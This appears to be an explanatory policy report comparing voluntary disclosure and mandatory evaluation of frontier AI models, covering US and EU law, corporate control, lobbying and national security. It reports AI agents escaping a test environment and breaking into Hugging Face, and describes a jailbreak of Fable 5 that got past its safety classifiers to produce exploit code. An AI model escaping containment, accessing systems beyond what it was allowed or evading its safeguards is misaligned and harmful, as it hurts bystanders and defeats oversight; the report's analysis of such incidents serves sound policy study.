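# Voluntary Transparency and Mandatory Evaluation for Frontier AI Developers

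## Disclosure, evaluation and the choice between them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers call the few companies that train such models frontier developers. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

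For years, frontier AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about their models. Two events in 2026 challenged that practice. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos led the White House to consider government review before release for the first time under the current administration. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

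A government that wants to know how dangerous a model is can read what the developer discloses or have someone else evaluate the model. The law can require either one or leave it voluntary. Current American practice includes both mandatory disclosure and voluntary outside testing, although people often assume that disclosure is voluntary and outside testing is mandatory.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes disclosure compulsory but not testing. Developers must publish safety information, including whether they used an outside evaluator, but they don't have to use one. Federal testing comes with very little disclosure. In August 2026, the leading developers agreed to let the federal government review their models under a voluntary framework, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public would not get to see the framework. In September,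 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked President Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The EU AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, by Soares's account. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to prove its compliance some other way.

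### What developers publish and what evaluators test

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing catastrophic risks and deciding whether to build or release a model. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found some version of a safety framework in all of them. The expected contents are now fairly settled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a federal draft with the state laws, lists risk thresholds and mitigations, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), internal governance, and decisions about using the model inside the company. Recent US laws and bills define "catastrophic" narrowly, as mass casualties, with thresholds between 50 and 100 deaths, or damage above $1 billion.

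The framework sets out what the developer promises to do in future. The developer publishes a system card with a particular model, describing the tests, the capabilities they revealed and the safeguards. State laws require a similar document, called a "transparency report", which also covers intended uses, restrictions and any role outsiders played in the assessment. A risk report comes out periodically and states the overall risk from all the developer's models, including those that only its own staff use. Covering internal models matters because they may never get a system card.

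All these documents come from the developer, and an outsider who doubts a number in one of them usually cannot rerun the test.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries to get dangerous work out of it. The evaluator picks an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, gives the model suitable tools and tasks that require that ability, and compares the result with a threshold. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

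Evaluators can also test a model's safeguards, for instance by trying to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse, or they can audit the company. A developer might pass a compliance audit even though its model got an alarming score on a capability test, provided that it responded to the score as its framework said it would. When a bill calls for "independent evaluation", it is worth checking which of these it means.

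### The bodies that test and enforce

In the United States, most government testing runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized it, but a draft House bill would do so, with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI needs developers' consent to test models before release, and has agreements to do so with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

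Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the government's body for testing AI models and also used to have "Safety" in its name. CSIS treats both name changes as part of a wider move away from safety language, though the state bills it studied kept the substance.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike CAISI, can impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late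 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as a preliminary tool and explains that the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate.

Private evaluators are the loosest category, and for now they mostly work by invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic's own plan includes desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. The FRONTIER Act would give private assessors legal status by licensing them as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that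 private testing groups lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Five arrangements, from promises to a power to block

Disclosure and evaluation policies differ in who compels what and in what a government may do about a bad result. Together, these choices produce five arrangements, which can be ranked by legal force.

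In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to write and publish safety frameworks. Breaking that promise violates no AI law. But *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission has signalled that it can act against deceptive claims about AI without an AI-specific statute. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by publishing something false than by publishing nothing.

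CAISI's agreements with developers are an established form of voluntary evaluation. Officials see models early but do not block releases, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted of the agreements made in May 2026. The June executive order added a second channel, which lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly bars using the section that sets up this channel to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

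The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, applies the voluntary approach to the use of private auditors. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) The signatories agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recorded in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

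California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mandate disclosure. Legislators in each state also considered requiring third-party evaluation but dropped the requirement before the final text, in New York after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits, a requirement that California and New York gave up, but no official has to approve a model before release. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in early June 2026. By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois with California and New York as states with frontier safety laws.

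Sources disagree about whether the EU's AI Act requires external evaluation. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS reads the text of the Act as containing no such mandate. Companies now have to respond to the Commissioner's reading, since her officials have already asked them how they use outside testers.

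The European Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the provider's consent and order the provider to take it off the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains these powers article by article. Fines run to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission has to decide to step in.

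By contrast, Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review each covered model before release, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the European design because it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Senate negotiators were also working on a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

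Nobody yet knows how the European power works in practice. In early December 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about their agents' escapes from test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

A requirement with more legal force does not always reveal more about a model. NSA testers with 30 days of voluntary access could easily learn more than anyone will from a framework that California requires the model's developer to publish. But the developer can end voluntary access, perhaps for the model that most needs testing.

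### The instruments and their status

The table also includes instruments with no legal force, because later laws borrowed from them. The oldest are the Biden administration's commitments of 2023. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to join them, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. Developers have also drafted proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint the day after the June executive order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes its main ideas, which are to write the state laws into federal law and then preempt (displace) them, to strengthen CAISI, and to prepare society for attacks and accidents. Anthropic, which had earlier recommended disclosure requirements, made its own proposal the same month.

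Committee records show the status of the two federal bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The White House announced a timetable for the Accord on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

| Instrument | Date | Type | Status in December 2026 | Source |
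| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments | 2023 | Voluntary promises on safety, testing and transparency | 16 companies by July 2024; no legal force | FedScoop |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary disclosure | 20 signatories; no legal force | CSIS |
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | Mandated disclosure; evaluation with power to block | Enforceable against model providers since 2 August 2026 | Help Net Security |
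| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary route to compliance with the Act | In use; Meta had not signed by July 2026 | Soares |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Mandated disclosure | In force | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Mandated disclosure | Enacted | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed 2026 | Mandated evaluation without a veto | Among the state frontier laws by September 2026 | Saxena |
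| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary evaluation | In effect; companies accepted an unpublished framework in August | Nolan |
| OpenAI and Anthropic proposals | June 2026 | Recommendations to lawmakers | No legal force | Institute for Security and Technology, on OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Mandated disclosure and evaluation; emergency power to suspend | In House committees | LegiScan |
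| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary evaluation | Outside auditors due by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | CNA |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November 2026 | Mandated evaluation with power to block | In House committees | MeriTalk |

Unless the current Congress passes the two federal bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, is already reworking it. Her new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go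 ahead without him.

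## Judging the case for oversight: concentrated capital

Building frontier models takes enormous amounts of money, and only a few companies have it. People who want more oversight often cite this concentration, but for different reasons. Some worry that AI borrowing could destabilise the financial system. Others object that a handful of founders control the companies, that the companies buy political influence, or that neither customers nor competitors can restrain them. There is evidence for all four complaints, but they call for different remedies, and only the last gives a strong reason to test models.

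### Borrowing and long-term commitments

Much of the money goes into data centres, which belong mainly to a small group of technology companies known as hyperscalers. Meta's capital spending reached $72 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in 2026, spent $20.7 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than half of it on AI.

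The companies increasingly borrow to pay for this. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would more than double over the year, to above $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bond borrowing by companies with investment-grade credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The AI sector as a whole issued more debt than most governments, including Britain's, borrow in a year, according to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

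Bonds are easier to count than the hyperscalers' other obligations, many of which don't appear on their balance sheets. The Bank of England put the companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to the debt. A company with a long lease on a data centre has to keep paying even if demand for its AI services collapses.

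Developers have made similar promises. Anthropic had to file a detailed account of its business with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public in November. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the computing contracts named in that filing at about $637 billion. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Some of the money also returns to its source. Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, while Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business.

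The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds have already become more selective about which data centres they finance. Yet on the day it published the warning, the Bank also set out plans to lower the capital requirements of British banks that lend mostly at home, which suggests it did not think AI debt was about to make them fail.

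These financial risks do not depend on whether a model is dangerous, since even a harmless one could set off a chain of defaults if nobody paid for it. The natural remedies are fuller disclosure of leases and guarantees, and closer supervision of the banks and funds that lend to the sector. Heavy financial commitments could plausibly also push a developer to release a model before it is ready, but the Bank's figures on what companies owe do not show how they decide on releases.

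### Who controls the companies

Anthropic's filing describes an unusually complex system of control with five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to a passage quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which they can do without losing any of this control.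 Amazon and Google, both large investors, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one.

But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board, using a special share it holds. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its chair runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees can elect and remove directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

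It is uncertain how much the trust could do in a real dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The trust's power has no expiry date, but the founders' power could eventually end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' voting shares disappear.

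Control is simpler at SpaceX. Musk has 85% of the vote, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, and the company's rules limit shareholders' ability to sue. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. Both companies qualify as "controlled companies", so stock-exchange rules do not require them to have a mostly independent board. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) point out in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* that most of Meta's directors are independent anyway. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company.

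Founder control is no longer rare. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. Technology companies with such structures have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so it is hard to object that founders cheat their shareholders. The objection is instead that a few people make decisions affecting everyone, and nobody outside can overrule them.

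The founders' voting control may be good or bad for safety. Founders who can't lose a vote can turn down a profitable release or insist on a reckless one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz read the filing as saying something weaker, that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

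The obvious response is to regulate governance, for example by requiring independent directors or a board safety committee. Anthropic already has such a committee, but it has also used its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The independent board committee promised in the White House Accord goes beyond the stock-exchange rules for SpaceX, which needs independent directors only on its audit committee.

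Even a board with real power can give way. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. They write that the board said it did not intend to bring him back, then reinstated him within days after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia makes chips and the scandal had nothing to do with model safety, but the episode is a reason not to expect too much from independent directors. Directors also depend on management for most of what they know about a model.

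### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, counted about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The headline quarterly figures in the three companies' filings total only $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a different legal definition of lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

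Some of this lobbying was directly about evaluation. OpenAI, for instance, discussed with Congress and the administration cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models and the design of safety oversight.

Campaign spending was much larger. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favours light federal regulation, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Musk put more than $445 million into the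 election, though not as part of a campaign about AI.

These numbers show that the group seeking stricter rules spent more than its main opponent. That makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. Spending in favor of stricter rules may not reassure people who fear that large companies write their own rules, since critics of regulation also accuse incumbents of using it to keep out competitors.

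The money did not reliably buy results. In the best-known contest, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost. Forty-one of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that such win rates can be misleading. The cryptocurrency industry's main political group won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

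Candidates did not always adopt the agenda of the groups that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good.

Stopping a law is easier than passing one, though. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so opponents can block a bill if 41 of the 44 Republicans side with them.

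Personal access to the president may matter more than any of this. In December 2025, after Huang had lobbied for months, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia later halted those shipments, and Congress is now considering tighter controls, so even this success may not last.

Better disclosure of lobbying and campaign money would address the problem most directly. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and one watchdog alleges that this broke election disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Political influence also matters to the design of evaluation, although a company's lobbying budget is not evidence of what its models can do. If companies can persuade officials to look away, a testing scheme that relies on private agreements and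 official discretion will be easier to weaken than one with duties set out in law.

### Suppliers, customers and bystanders

As in an ordinary market, an AI company that sells a bad product loses customers, because they notice when a model is worse at their work and can switch. Mowshowitz attributes a difficult third quarter for Anthropic partly to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's were improving.

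There is less choice further up the supply chain. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors it relies on a limited number of cloud providers and suppliers. Several of these are also its competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month for three years of computing capacity. Google sells Anthropic computing capacity, owns part of the company and trains competing models. A supplier in that position could use its control over computing to weaken a rival, or might compete less hard against a company it partly owns.

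Competition law exists for problems like these, and authorities could examine the contracts and shareholdings without testing any models. However, enforcing it might not make the models safer. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A company in that position would find it hard to slow down alone, and tougher competition would make it harder. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. Such an exemption might help companies coordinate on safety, but it could also help them collude.

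Competition also does not protect people who never bought the product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face was a bystander, and customers could not have prevented the break-in by switching to another AI provider. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would have had no dealings with its developer.

Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Liability and insurance can sometimes correct it. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and an insurer will charge the company more if it is careless. But Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times. Without an insurer, nobody outside the company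 would have to price the risk.

Concentrated capital helps a little, because a company worth around $2 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, can pay far more compensation than a start-up. But its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit, and compensation does not undo mass casualties.

This is the only one of the four arguments that leads directly to testing. If people outside the market bear the risk, and neither insurers nor courts can make the developer pay for all of it, somebody has to find out what the model can do before it causes harm. The developer can test the model itself, but it gains from a favourable result.

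### Size as a guide to danger

Critics of the concentration argument point out that size does not prove a model dangerous. A company can borrow tens of billions of dollars to rent out data centres without training a frontier model. Even a model's own size is only loosely linked to how dangerous it is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) found no research showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. It gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics.

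The reply is that regulators can use size to decide which developers to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems, and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The o1-mini example supports this reply, because the small model came from one of the largest developers. That example is partly why Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model.

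I think the reply is right, but it only shows that large developers are worth examining. Someone still has to test a particular model to find out whether it is dangerous. The reply could also weaken over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that AI-assisted research might reduce the computing needed to train a powerful model. And once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run and modify it without paying for the original training. The Bank of England singled out the growing sophistication of such open-weight models in its November report.

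### Whether existing regulators are enough

Financial exposure, founder control and market power are old problems that governments already have regulators for. It would be reasonable to let those regulators act before creating a new regime for AI. They have staff, legal powers and long experience with large companies, and they do not need to define a frontier model first.

Regulators are also already active. Katharine Braddick, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called the resilience of the financial system to a loss of confidence in AI "a very live part of our supervision". The US Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about security incidents and privacy policies. Courts may also rule on developers' conduct, since a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic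 harm.

Securities law has also produced some useful disclosure. Anthropic's filing has about 94 pages of risk factors, including warnings that its models may act in unintended or autonomous ways. Investors can sue companies over misleading statements in such documents, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz nonetheless thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and that much of it was boilerplate.

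This case is strong for borrowing, corporate control and market power. A legislator worried only about those issues should probably strengthen the existing regulators and leave model testing alone.

Existing oversight is much weaker for harm to bystanders. Securities rules protect investors, and they reach companies unevenly. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to list its shares and is not expected to go public before 2027, so the public has no equivalent filing to read. The FTC asked about security incidents after they had happened. The Bank of England can ask whether a lender would survive a fall in AI shares or a cyberattack, but it supervises financial firms, not AI developers. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called in November for countries to cooperate on testing new AI models before and after their release.

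## Judging the case for oversight: influence over national security

Frontier developers affect national security in three ways. Criminals and hostile states can misuse or steal their models. Governments come to rely on the models for military, intelligence and civilian work. Developers also decide who may use their models and for what, so a private company can restrict what a government does. All three issues became pressing in 2026, and each involved Anthropic.

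### Misuse and theft

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it was holding back, had found serious vulnerabilities in operating systems and in every major web browser. Attackers exploit these software flaws to break into computers.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anti-Abuse's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos uncovers thousands of zero-day defects across major platforms*. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

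By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic could not publish the details without helping attackers, but it explained how it had checked the results of a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical, so the model seldom reported a flaw that did not exist but often overrated a flaw's severity.

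Other organisations had similar results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, but they had fixed only 75 by 22 May. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Until the flaws were fixed, anyone with a comparable model could find and exploit them.

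In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, it released a model of this kind, Fable 5, to the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which only trusted partners can use, but that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block the answers. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the release.

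Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without the classifiers, so tests of its safeguards reveal little about what a thief would get. To find that out, an evaluator would have to test the model with its safeguards removed and inspect the company's security.

Glasswing also gave Anthropic unusual influence over who was safe, because the company chose which organisations could repair their software first. Its choices were sensible, since billions of people rely on the partners' products, and it briefed senior US officials before sharing the model. But no law set the criteria, and an organisation that Anthropic left out had nowhere to appeal.

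### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The order was an "is-informed letter", which applies export controls to a particular company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

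Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak only gave attackers what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also noted that the government had not published the order. CAISI tested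 the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

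The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. Anthropic presented them partly as an extension of work it was already doing, but its newest product had been off the market for over two weeks, so it was in a poor position to refuse. That pressure is relevant when officials describe later arrangements, such as the federal review that developers accepted in August, as voluntary.

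The government had some reason to act quickly, since even a few days' delay could have mattered if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared. But officials had no published standard for judging its severity. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have since begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily an attacker could use it and discover it. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low on the first measure. Some of the companies drafting the scale develop models that it would be used to judge, so a government should not simply adopt it. But using any such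 scale would have required officials to compare Fable 5 with other models before they acted.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

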